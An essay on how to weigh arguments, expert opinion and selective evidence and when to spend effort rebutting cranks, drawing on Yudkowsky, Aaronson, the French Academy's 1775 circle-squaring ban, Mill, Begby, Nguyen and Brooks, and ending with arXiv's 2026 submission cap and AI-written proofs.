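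Yudkowsky explains this with conditional independence. Two things are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. His example is a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90% whether or not you also know that it is night, so the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

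In the same way, the truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. If the expert's opinion depends on the truth only through the argument, then

P(true | argument, expert) = P(true | argument)

Suppose a claim is 50% likely to be true. A good argument for it, meaning one that survives a complete check, exists 80% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. An expert endorses the claim 90% of the time when there is a good argument and 20% of the time when there isn't. (All these figures are invented.)

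| What you know | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The expert endorses it, and you haven't seen the argument | 74% |
| You have checked the argument and it is good | 89% |
| The argument is good and the expert endorses the claim | 89% |
| The argument is good and the expert rejects the claim | 89% |

In real life the last row would usually be wrong, because an expert who rejects a claim despite a good argument may know something that the argument leaves out. Suppose that, among claims supported by a good argument, she endorses 90% of the true ones and only 45% of the false ones, because she has often heard of the counterevidence. Her endorsement would then raise your confidence in the claim from 89% to 94%, and her rejection would lower it to 59%. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can eliminate authority entirely, both for this reason and because judging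 a step in an argument may take decades of experience. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on the essay, pointed out that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them.

Screening off also requires that you can check the argument. An amateur usually can't check a proof, even if she finds no flaw in it, so a specialist's opinion still matters a great deal to her. Another commenter observed that popular cranks and their audiences tend to believe they know enough to follow the technical points.

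An argument that depends on invented sources is partly testimony. If a hoax video cites a laboratory report that you can't look up, you are trusting its maker about the report, however clear the logic is. The evidence that Costello and colleagues' language model made up worked the same way.

Spot checks can easily miss invented citations if you make too few of them. Suppose an argument has ten citations and the author invented three. If you look up two at random, you will miss all the fakes 47% of the time, but if you look up five, you will miss them only 8% of the time. Finding a fake is also a reason to trust the other citations less, because the same person chose them.

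Some subjects have too much evidence for one person to check. Yudkowsky says not to apply his own advice to global warming, for example, because someone who tries to check the evidence personally will do worse than someone who tries to decide which authority to trust. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and someone who checks only part of it can easily miss the flaw. So the quality of the people who checked the rest matters again, as does how an expert consensus formed.

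### Seven heads from an unknown number of tosses

A speaker can also mislead you with statements that are all true. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky describes a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and you consider the two possibilities equally likely. Somebody tosses it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. He argues that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which tosses to report.

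Suppose an advocate who wants you to believe that a coin favours heads shows you seven genuine heads. In a complete record of tosses, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If he tossed the coin seven times and showed you every result, the likelihood ratio is 2⁷, or 128. Other ways of choosing which tosses to show you give very different ratios.

| How the advocate came to show seven heads | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin favours heads |
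|---|---|---|
| He tossed seven times and showed every toss | 128 | 99% |
| He tossed ten times and would show seven heads if he had them | 28 | 97% |
| He tossed twenty times and would show seven heads if he had them | 1.9 | 66% |
| He kept tossing until he had seven heads | 1 | 50% |
| He tossed twenty times and showed every head | 1/64 | 1.5% |

In the fourth case he would have ended up with seven heads whichever coin he had, so you learn nothing. In the fifth, you can work out that the other thirteen tosses were tails, and his seven heads are good evidence against him.

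Usually you don't know which row you are in. Suppose you are 95% sure that he tossed seven times and showed you everything, and 5% suspicious that he kept tossing until he had seven heads. Even that small suspicion should lower your probability that the coin favours heads from 99% to 68%. An honest tosser rarely gets seven heads in a row, even with a coin that favours them, whereas someone who tosses until he has seven always gets them. A record this one-sided is therefore evidence of selection, and it raises your suspicion from 5% to about 64%.

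The most useful question to ask an advocate is how much evidence he went through to find what he presents. The same question applies to the few seconds of film in the Moon hoax videos.

*The Bottom Line*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, describes two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Each owner wants you to think it is in their box, and an advocate argues for whichever owner pays him more. From his written conclusion, you learn only which owner paid more. You can still learn something from his arguments, since it is usually harder to make a convincing case for something false. If he had searched hard and found only three weak signs that the diamond was in his client's box, you could reasonably suspect that the box was empty.

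Hearing a second advocate argue the other side gets you much closer to the full record, and courts rely on this. Yudkowsky thinks two biased arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possibilities, but many real questions have more.

He also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore whatever you dislike. If you already know the subject well, you probably know the best evidence on your own side, so you have no reason to suppose your opponent is hiding more of it, and the uncomfortable facts count in full. Someone who has never heard of the Apollo flags should be wary of the clip because it shows one side, while someone who has watched all the film should know that the clip is misleading and can say why.

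### Debunking a belief by its history

Lewis was right that you can't show a belief is false by explaining why someone holds it, but the explanation can still take away their reason for holding it. This is called genealogical debunking. In *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, Ward (2010) discusses Freud's account of the belief that all good is eventually rewarded and all evil punished, perhaps after death. Freud traced the belief to people's need to make their helplessness bearable, and concluded that they aren't justified in holding it.

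Citing the cause of a belief is not enough to discredit it, since every belief has a cause. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, points out that he believes his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. This memory both explains and justifies his belief. Ward mentions a driver who thinks her car needs servicing because it makes a clunking noise. Learning that a belief has a cause like these should make you more confident in it.

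A debunker needs to identify a cause that would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Philosophers call a belief sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. Rebus Community's *Debunking Arguments against Theistic Belief* gives the example of believing that an office door is open because you can see that it is. If Freud is right, the belief in final justice isn't sensitive, because people would need comfort just as much in a universe without final justice. In that case, the fact that people believe in it is no evidence for it. The claim may still be true, and someone may have other reasons for it that Freud's account doesn't address.

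Debunking works best against an argument that starts from the fact that people believe something. Suppose the friend says that so many people doubt the Moon landings that there must be something in it. He is arguing that the best explanation of their doubts is that the hoax theory is true. Klement argues that offering a better explanation is then a fair reply, not a fallacy. You can point out that millions of people watched the Fox documentary. This undercuts his argument, though you will need the laser reflector to show that his conclusion is false.

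The friend can answer that you believe in the landings only because your school taught you so, and he may be right. If NASA had staged them perfectly, your teachers would have said the same things, so strictly your belief isn't sensitive either. But no belief about distant events could pass that test, because a good enough deception would fool anyone. It is more useful to ask how much likelier your evidence is if the landings happened than if they didn't. The school lesson may be only modestly likelier, but the Moon rocks are far likelier.

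This is the right test for your own opinions as well as other people's. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, begins with the accusation that you only believe something because you are a liberal, a Christian or an American. Such influences are so common that some philosophers worry that many of our beliefs are unjustified. Her rule about disagreement suggests the less drastic response of revising a belief only as far as you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. Being raised to hold a view gives you little reason either to keep it or to think it false.

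Some cases fall in between. Yarandi calls them gray cases in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, because learning about such an influence worries you but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that you then have a reason to try to settle the worry, though you aren't required to. For example, if you notice that everyone you know shares your view of some policy, you could read the best critic of that view before deciding whether to change your mind.

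Lewis noticed a problem for anyone who refuses to apply the test to himself. If the origins of all beliefs discredit them, then this theory is discredited too. If only some beliefs are tainted, you need a way to tell which, and asking whose wishes they suit isn't enough, since some of the things people wish for are true.

### Judging a charge of bad faith

People argue in bad faith when they pretend to offer honest reasons but don't believe what they say or don't care whether it is true. A lawyer defending a client isn't in bad faith, because everyone in court knows what a lawyer's job is. Daryl Davis will never be persuaded by the Klansmen he argues with, but he isn't in bad faith either, as long as he doesn't pretend to be open to persuasion.

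It is easy to accuse a speaker of insincerity but hard to prove it. The accusation often amounts to Bulverism, as when someone concludes that a friend who says the Moon landings were faked must be lying, because nobody could sincerely believe that. People sincerely believe all sorts of false things, so the accusation should be judged by how often a sincere but mistaken person would behave the same way.

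A motive is usually weak evidence of bad faith. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a speaker is in bad faith, and then learn that he makes money from his view. If 80% of bad-faith speakers on the subject have money at stake and 40% of sincere ones do, the chance rises only to 18%. Now suppose he admits in private that his clip leaves out the part where nobody touches the pole, and the next week shows the same clip to a new audience. If bad-faith speakers would do this 80% of the time and sincere ones 5% of the time, the chance rises from 18% to 78%. These numbers are invented, but you can often learn more from what a speaker does after a correction than from who pays him.

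In 2005 Howard Barker, a Canadian government climate scientist, showed an audience a slide stating that people with much to lose from a change of policy backed almost all criticisms of climate predictions. According to *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy*, he later agreed that he meant it as a warning to scrutinise the critics' arguments carefully. That is a reasonable use of the charge, which gives listeners a reason to be careful with whatever rests on a critic's word, including the choice of evidence and citations. It doesn't show that the critic's arguments fail, so someone still needs to check them.

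Even a well-founded charge against the speaker doesn't settle whether to reply. If he doesn't care what is true, you have little hope of changing his mind, so you lose that reason for answering. But the people listening may be sincere, and the argument is as likely to persuade them as if an honest person had made it. For their sake, it is still just as worth answering.

Bad faith does change how best to answer. A speaker who ignores corrections can keep you busy indefinitely, so there is little point in answering each new claim. It makes more sense to address the audience and show them something they can check without trusting either of you. With the flag, you could play the clip from where he stopped it so they can see the cloth go still.

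## Who has to answer, and how much time a bad argument deserves

It takes a few seconds to say that a flag waved on the Moon. Answering that claim properly took engineering drawings, two successive photographs and a vacuum chamber. In 2013 Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, joked that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it, an idea now called Brandolini's law. He hadn't measured anything, but refuting a false claim takes more work because it requires finding out what is true and explaining it, while the claim only has to sound plausible.

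In the comment that Astral Codex Ten reprinted, Scott Aaronson says he gets emails from crackpots every day, many of them about P versus NP, the most famous problem in his field. It asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. He can't write 25,000 words, the length of Alexander's ivermectin article, to show why each crackpot is wrong, so "as a matter of survival" he goes by whether the sender seems like an idiot.

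One reply of that length a day would come to more than nine million words a year. Alexander's article was a better use of words, because many people were deciding whether to take the drug. A reply to a crackpot has one reader, who has probably made up his mind. Alexander himself tells young people to feel free to ignore conspiracy theories they don't believe.

### Ten minutes for a famous proof

Aaronson has better rules for judging claimed proofs than whether the sender seems like an idiot, which is a fact about the sender rather than the proof. In January 2008 people asked his opinion of a preprint he hadn't read, which claimed a fast method for deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. Three commenters on his blog said it looked good, and László Babai, a leading expert on the problem, set everything else aside to study it. The author then withdrew the claim because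 of a mistake.

Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* asks how to decide "in ten minutes or less" whether a paper claiming a breakthrough is worth reading. If he is too strict, people will remember him as the reactionary who missed another self-taught genius like Ramanujan. If he is too lenient, he will spend his life proofreading crackpots' papers. He decides from the text alone, without considering the author's reputation.

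Some of Aaronson's signs concern presentation. The author doesn't use TeX, the standard typesetting system in mathematics, or explains textbook material at length, or dwells on the result's deep philosophical implications. Aaronson estimates that checking for TeX alone catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. Other signs show that the author has a poor grasp of the problem. The author misunderstands the question, ignores earlier work, goes into technicalities without presenting a new idea, or promises a proof in the abstract but ends with a method that "seems to work".

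The remaining three can expose a bad proof before anyone has found the faulty step:

- **It would prove too much.** Somebody claims to show that computers can't solve a certain logic puzzle quickly, but the same reasoning would apply to a simpler puzzle that computers do solve quickly.
- **It contradicts a known impossibility result.** Aaronson once spent four months proving such a result, and he has since rejected papers that violate it without reading them.
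- **Its methods seem too weak.** If a friend in Boston blindfolds you, drives you around for twenty minutes and says you are in Beijing, you are probably in Chinatown, even if all the signs are in Chinese.

The first two are rebutting defeaters in Pollock's sense, because they count against the proof's conclusion or something that follows from its method. The signs about presentation are evidence only about the author's reliability. Aaronson says a paper can fail some of the tests and be right, or pass them all and be wrong, so the list is better for deciding what to read than what to believe. Readers can also disagree about whether a paper passes. One commenter thought a celebrated and correct paper on testing for prime numbers failed three of the tests, but Aaronson disagreed because he had seen a big new idea in it.

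Suppose a specialist gets one claimed proof a day, and reading each one properly takes ten hours. Reading a year's worth would take 3,650 hours, or about two working years. Screening each one for ten minutes would take 61 hours a year. If the screen discards 95% of the wrong papers, about 18 remain, which take another 180 hours to read. But suppose it also discards one correct proof in ten. If five specialists screened each paper independently, all five would discard a correct proof only once in 100,000 times. If they all use the same screening criteria, though, they will tend to discard the same correct proofs.

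### The French Academy and the squared circle

In eighteenth-century France, people who thought they had squared the circle sent their work to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris. Squaring a circle means constructing a square of exactly the same area with only a ruler and compass. Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882 that this is impossible.

More than a century earlier, on 3 May 1775, the Academy had voted to receive and examine no more papers on squaring the circle. According to Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, it had received more than 300 since 1686. The vote was finally prompted by Dufé de la Frainaye, a valet to the Duke of Orléans, whose first attempt the Academy had criticised severely in 1772. He now claimed that π is exactly 256/81, about 3.16, having defined the square root of a quantity as one eighth of it. The minute mentions only squaring the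 circle, but Jacob says the ban also covered perpetual motion machines and attempts to divide an angle into three equal parts.

They had tried less drastic measures first. They assigned fewer reviewers to these papers, or quietly lost the papers. François Nicole drew up tables of polygons so that a reviewer could reject a wrong value of π by looking it up. In 1754 Jean-Étienne Montucla published a history of the problem, partly to discourage new attempts, but it was too difficult for the people it was meant to discourage. Fewer papers arrived in the late 1750s, though Jacob thinks the main cause was probably the Seven Years' War.

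The Academy published four reasons for its decision. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had shown that no general method could square every slice of a circle, which suggested that squaring the whole circle was impossible too. Over more than seventy years, the academicians had found that criticising these papers was useless. A rumour that governments had promised rewards kept people trying, and a public declaration might end the rumour. The obsession was also ruining families, so it was humane to discourage it.

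These reasons vary in quality. The first is suggestive but not a proof, so the academicians acted on strong grounds without being certain. The rumour did exist, partly because newspapers garbled the terms of a legacy that paid for a prize in navigation, and about one in ten circle-squarers asked for a reward. The last reason was exaggerated, since Jacob identified about 150 authors and found that only ten or so behaved unreasonably when defending their work.

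There is plenty of evidence for the second reason. Between 1742 and 1745 the mathematician Jean d'Alembert wrote six reports on ten papers by the monk Ancelot, who kept making the same mistake in slightly different forms. Nicole spent four large pages showing that Clerget's value of π was wrong in the eighth decimal place, and Clerget answered with a 65-page pamphlet. A lawyer called Seguin admitted, after some patient letters, that he hadn't understood the problem, and then sent in another solution.

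But these are the people who wrote back. About 150 authors sent some 300 papers, an average of two each, and Ancelot alone sent ten, so many must have sent only one. Some of those may have read the report and seen their mistake. The academicians would rarely have heard from them, so they probably underestimated how useful criticism was.

D'Alembert pressed for the ban, while some of his colleagues wanted to go on teaching. One of them, the astronomer Edme Jeaurat, had written nearly all the reports for more than ten years. In 1775 he took over an astronomical periodical and had much less time for the reports, which probably also helps explain why the ban came when it did.

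A published rule with reasons is different from deciding that La Frainaye was a fool. The Academy's rule applied equally to a valet and a professor, and it warned people before they spent years on the problem. Critics could dispute its reasons and ask the Academy to repeal it if those reasons failed. The Academy still turned papers away without showing where each went wrong, but its first reason did bear on their conclusion. The rule was safe because that reason covered every paper of the kind, however clever. A geology journal that refused all papers on continental drift in 1930 because most were poor would have shut out Wegener's good evidence.

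The rule didn't stop people hoping. In 1785 a man called Pierre Lanous wrote to ask for his prize.

### Do experts owe dissenters a hearing?

The philosopher of science Helen Longino holds that a community's conclusions count as knowledge only if its members expose them to effective criticism. This requires recognised places to criticise, shared public standards, a fair hearing for people of differing status, and what she calls uptake, which means that the community doesn't just tolerate critics but has views that respond to criticism over time. If the same condition applies to critics, it limits what they can ask for. Ancelot ignored six reports, so he had little reason to complain about not getting a seventh.

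Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued in 2015 that some dissent harms research, because scientists have to spend time on it and may become timid about what they publish. They said dissent is harmful in this way if four conditions all hold: wrongly rejecting the accepted view would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, it protects producers from risk at the public's expense, and the producers and the public are largely different people. A study paid for by a coal company would meet all four if it left out the warmest years and treated needless regulation as a worse mistake than needless flooding. The Moon hoax theory fails the first, because wrongly rejecting the Moon landings would do little harm.

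Kristen Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín doubt that anyone can reliably draw this line. They examined limits others had proposed on scientists' duty to seek out and engage dissenters, and found that these could exclude valuable critics. Requiring dissenters to share a field's standards, for example, would exclude people who think those standards are bad. They also think attacking dissent does little to address the reasons people distrust scientists.

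They are right about the borderline cases, but people can sort clear cases without a sharp line, as the Academy did. Their objection also matters more for discrediting a dissenter in public, which can frighten off other critics, than for leaving a paper unread. Leaving it unread does much less harm, especially if the author can send it to someone else.

These are duties of scientists, and the friend's dinner companions may not be scientists. Quassim Cassam thinks ordinary people also have a duty to respond, even to challenges he calls "crackpot". He denies that you can keep your right to be confident "without having to lift a finger", and thinks most citizens could learn to refute the claims of 9/11 conspiracy theorists. McCormick (2023) objects in *Engaging with "Fringe" Beliefs* that being able to refute a claim doesn't make it a good use of limited time. Cassam's claim about confidence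 is also doubtful if an amateur can still know something after failing to find a fault in an argument against it.

McCormick thinks that engaging is usually good but not obligatory. She says the decision should depend on the believer's background and motives, how harmful the belief is, how far it could spread, and your relationship with the believer. A friend who lost his job, spent months online and started repeating the claims of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal, deserves much more of your time than a politician who lies about election fraud. Robin McKenna adds that some people have no duty to engage, because others already disbelieve them unfairly and arguing could make them lose knowledge they have.

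### Whether silence means agreement

The friend at dinner also has an audience. Sanford Goldberg argues that in ordinary conversation people are entitled, by default, to take silence after a claim as acceptance of it. Anyone who rejects the claim then has a reason to show it, unless speaking up would be too burdensome or something else obviously explains the silence. If nobody answers the remark about the flag, a child at the table could fairly conclude that the adults agree.

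Jennifer Lackey is more doubtful, since people also stay quiet out of shyness, boredom, politeness or fear of the speaker. Suppose 90% of those who agree would say nothing, and so would 60% of those who disagree. One person's silence then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favour of agreement. If the speaker is their boss, nearly everyone will stay silent whatever they think, and the ratio will be close to 1.

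Even on Goldberg's view, the duty takes little effort to meet. He asks listeners to signal that they don't accept the claim, and they can do that by saying "I don't think that's right," without running an experiment. The duty doesn't cover the emails Aaronson receives, because nobody else sees whether he answers them. Still, a short refusal may be better for the sender than no reply. An outsider who commented on the *Ten Signs* wrote that almost no academics reply to him, and he thanked the few who send one polite line saying they don't have time.

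### One good answer for everybody

Lackey compares the duty to object with the duty to give to charity. Nobody has to give to every cause, and how much you should give depends on what others have given and how much you can afford. Similarly, a senior professor can usually object at less risk than a student can. On her account, the duty to object belongs first to the group, and its members share it out.

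That suits the problem of limited time well. If a field has published one good answer to the flag argument, an engineer who gets an email about it can reply with a link. The answer has to be easy to find and written for the people who need it, which Montucla's book wasn't. It also has to address the best current version of the argument, including the flag that sways as David Scott runs past.

When a duty is shared, everyone can assume somebody else is doing it. NASA left the Moon-landing hoax theory almost unanswered for decades. The French Academy relied on Jeaurat, and it lost patience in the same year that he ran out of spare time. A field that wants good public answers probably has to ask particular people to write them and give them credit for it. Alexander, who took on ivermectin without being asked, says that if he argued badly, smarter people should take over.

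### Screening papers and proofs in 2026

Volunteers still do much of this work. arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, relies on them to turn away unsuitable submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The number of papers had previously taken eight years to double. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026.

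On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap. Moderators used to have to restrain only the rare person who submitted far more papers than most people had time to write, but AI tools have removed that practical limit. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks. arXiv had already begun requiring newcomers to get an endorsement from an existing author, and had threatened one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work.

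The cap is a published rule with reasons, like the Academy's, but it applies regardless of content, so it restricts someone with ten excellent papers as much as someone with ten bad ones. Avasthi (2026) objects that the pace of science now depends on how much time moderators have, and points out that rejected papers count towards the limit. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152. That is 4% more than in September, compared with an average monthly rise of about 3% over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the cap, but it hasn't produced an obvious drop.

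Mathematicians have a related problem with papers that aren't bad. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call this "industrial pollution". In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes accepted only when people have read it, criticised it and put it to use. DeMillo and Lipton think people don't have enough attention to do that for so many manuscripts. This is a good argument that mathematicians can't absorb this many proofs at once, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the theorems are true.

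Aaronson's signs about presentation are now of little use because language models write perfect TeX and cite earlier work. His tests of substance still apply, and AI can help with the checking. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports that many colleagues run drafts through a model before posting them, which sometimes catches serious mistakes. In his comparison of arXiv papers, a search for counterexamples turned up errors that required reworking a central claim in 5.95% of 656 earlier papers and 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September 2026. The second figure represents two papers, and the two groups may differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that checking before posting helps.

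Other proposals deal with papers that AI helps to write. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) proposes that journals and conferences require authors to give detailed accounts of how they used AI. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a public website where mathematicians can examine, correct and eventually validate AI-generated proofs. If people use the site, one careful reading of a proof could serve everyone, as a field's public answer to an argument does.

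Computer-checked proofs change the balance of effort more than any of these. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated axioms and definitions. Aaronson wrote in 2008 that wishing everyone would write proofs this way was like wishing everyone wore seat belts. AI can now do much of the translation into Lean, so it is more reasonable to ask the sender of a claimed proof for a version that Lean accepts. The sender then does most of the work, a computer checks the proof quickly, and the sender's reputation no longer matters.

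Somebody still has to read the definitions. If La Frainaye had defined a square root in a proof assistant as one eighth of a quantity, the program would have accepted whatever followed from that definition. Proof assistants also can't check an argument about flags.

For those arguments, a language model can write the reply, as one did for Costello and colleagues on a scale impractical for human experts. This saves less time if a person has to check the reply for invented evidence before sending it. A crackpot can also have a model write his answer in seconds, so Aaronson could get 25,000 words back for every 25,000 he sent, and he would still have to decide whether to read them.

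## The case for answering with reasons

If answering a bad argument takes ten times as much work as making one, people need a good reason to do it. The most famous reasons come from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) that a society loses something when it silences an opinion nearly everybody rejects, whether that opinion is true, partly true or completely false.

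### Mill's three cases

Silencing a true opinion keeps people in error. Censors usually feel sure that the opinion is false, but so did the Athenians who condemned Socrates. Mill wrote that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility."

More often, Mill thought, a rejected opinion contains some truth that the accepted one lacks. His example is Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who told eighteenth-century admirers of civilisation that people were better off living simply. Mill thought the admirers were nearer the truth overall, but that they had missed how far polite society corrupts people, which Rousseau had noticed.

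*On Liberty* argues that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Even a completely false opinion is useful, because people who have to defend the truth against it remember why they believe the truth. Without opponents, they hold the truth as a prejudice and in time forget what it means.

Mill was arguing against coercion by law or public opinion, and declining to discuss your friend's flag at dinner doesn't coerce him. But some of Mill's reasons for letting people speak are also reasons for answering them, and some of those still apply when you are nearly certain they are wrong.

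Mill's argument from fallibility is much weaker when you have good reason to be nearly certain. If you are 99.9% sure that astronauts landed on the Moon, and right to be, there is at most one chance in a thousand that hearing out a friend who denies it will correct you. Mill would answer that you can be so sure only because anyone is free to prove you wrong. He said that even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody could question it, and physicists did later find that Newton's laws are only approximately right. But that argument only requires somebody competent to examine new objections, so you don't have to examine your friend's yourself.

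The argument from partial truth is stronger, because people can be nearly certain of a general claim and still be wrong about the details, as happened with ivermectin.

Mill's argument about understanding applies even when you have no doubt that your view is right. Most people accept the Moon landings on their teachers' word and couldn't say why the flag ripples. Someone who has answered a friend's claim that the landings were faked knows that a bar in the hem held the flag out, and why cloth swings for longer without air. Mill added that you have to hear objections from people who believe them, not only from your own teachers, who present them along with refutations.

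Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side, so he would probably have accepted the French Academy's refusal to consider attempts to square the circle. An expert who has met an objection twice also learns little from answering it a third time. Mill's arguments give everyone a reason to answer a few false opinions, and a community a reason to have some people keep answering them. They mostly leave out what an answer does for the person who holds the false opinion.

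### What a dismissal tells a believer

Suppose somebody is 80% sure of a theory, and an expert responds by calling its supporters idiots. How much this should change the person's confidence depends on how likely the expert was to say it if the theory were true, compared with if it were false.

If critics would have insulted him either way, the insult has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should stay 80% sure. But he may think experts with a good answer would sometimes give it, while experts with something to hide never would. The leaders of his movement may have told him this and predicted the insult. If he thinks a dismissal is 90% likely when the leaders are right and 70% likely when they are wrong, his odds rise from 4 to 1 to about 5.1 to 1, which makes him about 84% sure.

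Suppose the expert explains what is wrong with the particular fact that impressed him, and an explanation that good is four times as likely to be available if the theory is false. His odds in favor of the theory then fall from 4:1 to 1:1.

| What the believer hears | Chance if the theory is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dismissal that critics would issue anyway | 90% | 90% | 80% |
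| A dismissal that he thinks honest critics would sometimes avoid | 90% | 70% | 84% |
| A specific rebuttal | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The figures are invented, but the rows differ even though the believer uses Bayes' rule correctly each time. If he hears both the predicted dismissal and the rebuttal, he ends at 56%, so the insult cancels part of the rebuttal's effect. If he hears ten predicted dismissals and treats them as independent, he reaches 98%. That would be an easy mistake to make, but a mistake nonetheless, because critics copy each other just as believers do.

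A believer who knows how many letters experts get should raise his estimate of how likely a dismissal is if the theory is false. If he raises it to 90%, the same as if the theory is true, the dismissal tells him nothing. A polite line saying that the expert has no time helps here, because it gives the believer an innocent explanation for the expert's silence on the theory.

### Warning people about the evidence to come

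The philosopher Endre Begby calls the leaders' tactic evidential preemption. A speaker makes a claim and warns that others will offer evidence against it. The speaker adds that listeners needn't take this evidence seriously, because it is misleading or the speaker has already allowed for it. A listener who has reason to trust the speaker then has reason to discount the evidence when it arrives. Begby thinks this lets speakers inoculate an audience against the truth, and he calls the abuse of this tactic epistemic grooming.

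The tactic isn't always abusive. A doctor who warns new parents that they will read online that vaccines cause autism helps them by using the same tactic. The difference is whether the speaker deserves the listener's trust, which is hard to judge from inside the relationship.

C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher, uses preemption to distinguish two kinds of closed community. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear from the other side. People in an echo chamber do, but they have learned to distrust everyone outside, so each hostile remark confirms what their leaders said about outsiders. Someone in a bubble may change her mind as soon as she sees the missing evidence, but someone in an echo chamber gets that evidence from a source she already distrusts.

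This problem affects rebuttal as well as dismissal. If the leaders have warned that the authorities will produce a slick answer, the believer may think a good rebuttal is only twice as likely when the theory is false as when it is true. His confidence will then fall from 80% to 67% instead of to 50%. Leaders can't so easily preempt evidence the believer can check for himself, such as the rest of the flag film.

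Nguyen thinks that people leave echo chambers mainly by coming to trust someone outside. His example is Derek Black, the child of a prominent American white nationalist, who left the movement after a Jewish fellow student repeatedly invited Black to Friday dinner. Rebuttal also played a part, since another student spent many hours with Black going through the movement's claims about race. One case can't show which mattered more, but it suggests that reasons work best when they come from someone who has already behaved decently.

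### What people expect of experts

Brooks (2023), in *On the Origin of Conspiracy Theories*, argues that dismissals not only leave existing believers unmoved but also give people a reason to suspect a conspiracy in the first place. He starts with the example of a woman called Smith, whose husband is secretly planning her surprise birthday party. She notices that he is suddenly getting a lot of calls and texts. When she asks about it, he denies it and suggests she is imagining things. His behaviour puzzles her more than the calls did, and she starts to wonder whether he is having an affair.

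Brooks says people in open societies assume that scientists, academics and journalists are honestly trying to find the truth, and so expect them to consider new evidence and answer opponents fairly. When an expert sneers at a question, the person who asked it looks for an explanation. He is unlikely to conclude that he is stupid, and Brooks thinks he is also unlikely to conclude that the expert is. He may instead decide that she is arrogant, biased or speaking outside her field, all of which are reasons to trust her less. Or he may decide that she is a shill or isn't seeking the truth, which is the beginning of a conspiracy theory.

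Brooks's best example is Roswell. In 1947 the US Army announced that it had recovered a "flying disc" in New Mexico, then said it was a weather balloon. Decades later the Air Force concluded that the debris had probably come from a secret balloon programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests. For years officials, academics and journalists laughed at people who doubted the weather balloon story. Like Smith, the doubters correctly suspected that somebody was hiding something, but were wrong about what it was.

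The theory can't explain every case. No experts had sneered at Bill Kaysing before he wrote his book on the Moon landings, and NASA's later response was mostly silence. Brooks claims only to have found one source of conspiracy theories. He gives examples and predicts that such beliefs will be most common where trust is lowest, but he offers no measurements.

People also expect more of experts than experts owe them. Sovereign citizens, who believe that maritime law secretly replaced ordinary law in the United States, expect judges to debate the point. Brooks says that judges have no duty to do so, although refusing still looks suspicious to the defendants. His standard is less demanding than it first appears. An expert can meet it by saying "I'm not sure, I'll have to think about it" or by inviting a confused student to talk during office hours. Brooks also puts the main burden on experts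 who have chosen public work, such as appearing on television, because talking to the public is part of their job. So Aaronson's objection about lack of time is a good one for a researcher with a full inbox but weaker for a professional debunker.

Brooks has a further argument that is useful even to people who want to expose frauds. Some promoters of fringe views are in it for the money, and experts should say so, but listeners will believe the accusation only if experts don't make it against everybody. Suppose they call 95% of people with a false theory cranks, along with 80% of people who have a good point. The label then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If they used it for half of the first group and 2% of the second, the ratio would be 25. (These numbers are invented too.)

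### Alexander, Kavanagh and the underwater pyramids

Scott Alexander ran into the problem as a teenager, after reading Graham Hancock's *Fingerprints of the Gods*, which argues that a lost civilisation came before the ones historians know. As he tells it on Astral Codex Ten, the case included similar legends from distant cultures, erosion that seemed to make the Sphinx at least 10,000 years old, and pyramids on the sea floor. When he looked for the sceptics' answers, he found them saying that believers were stupid and racist, and that no mainstream historian agreed with them. So he learned to scuba dive and visited one of the sites, where he found the "pyramids".

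It took him about five years to abandon the belief on his own. He learned enough geology to understand how natural processes can produce rock that looks artificial. He also noticed that the books contradicted one another, putting Atlantis in the Atlantic, the Pacific or Antarctica.

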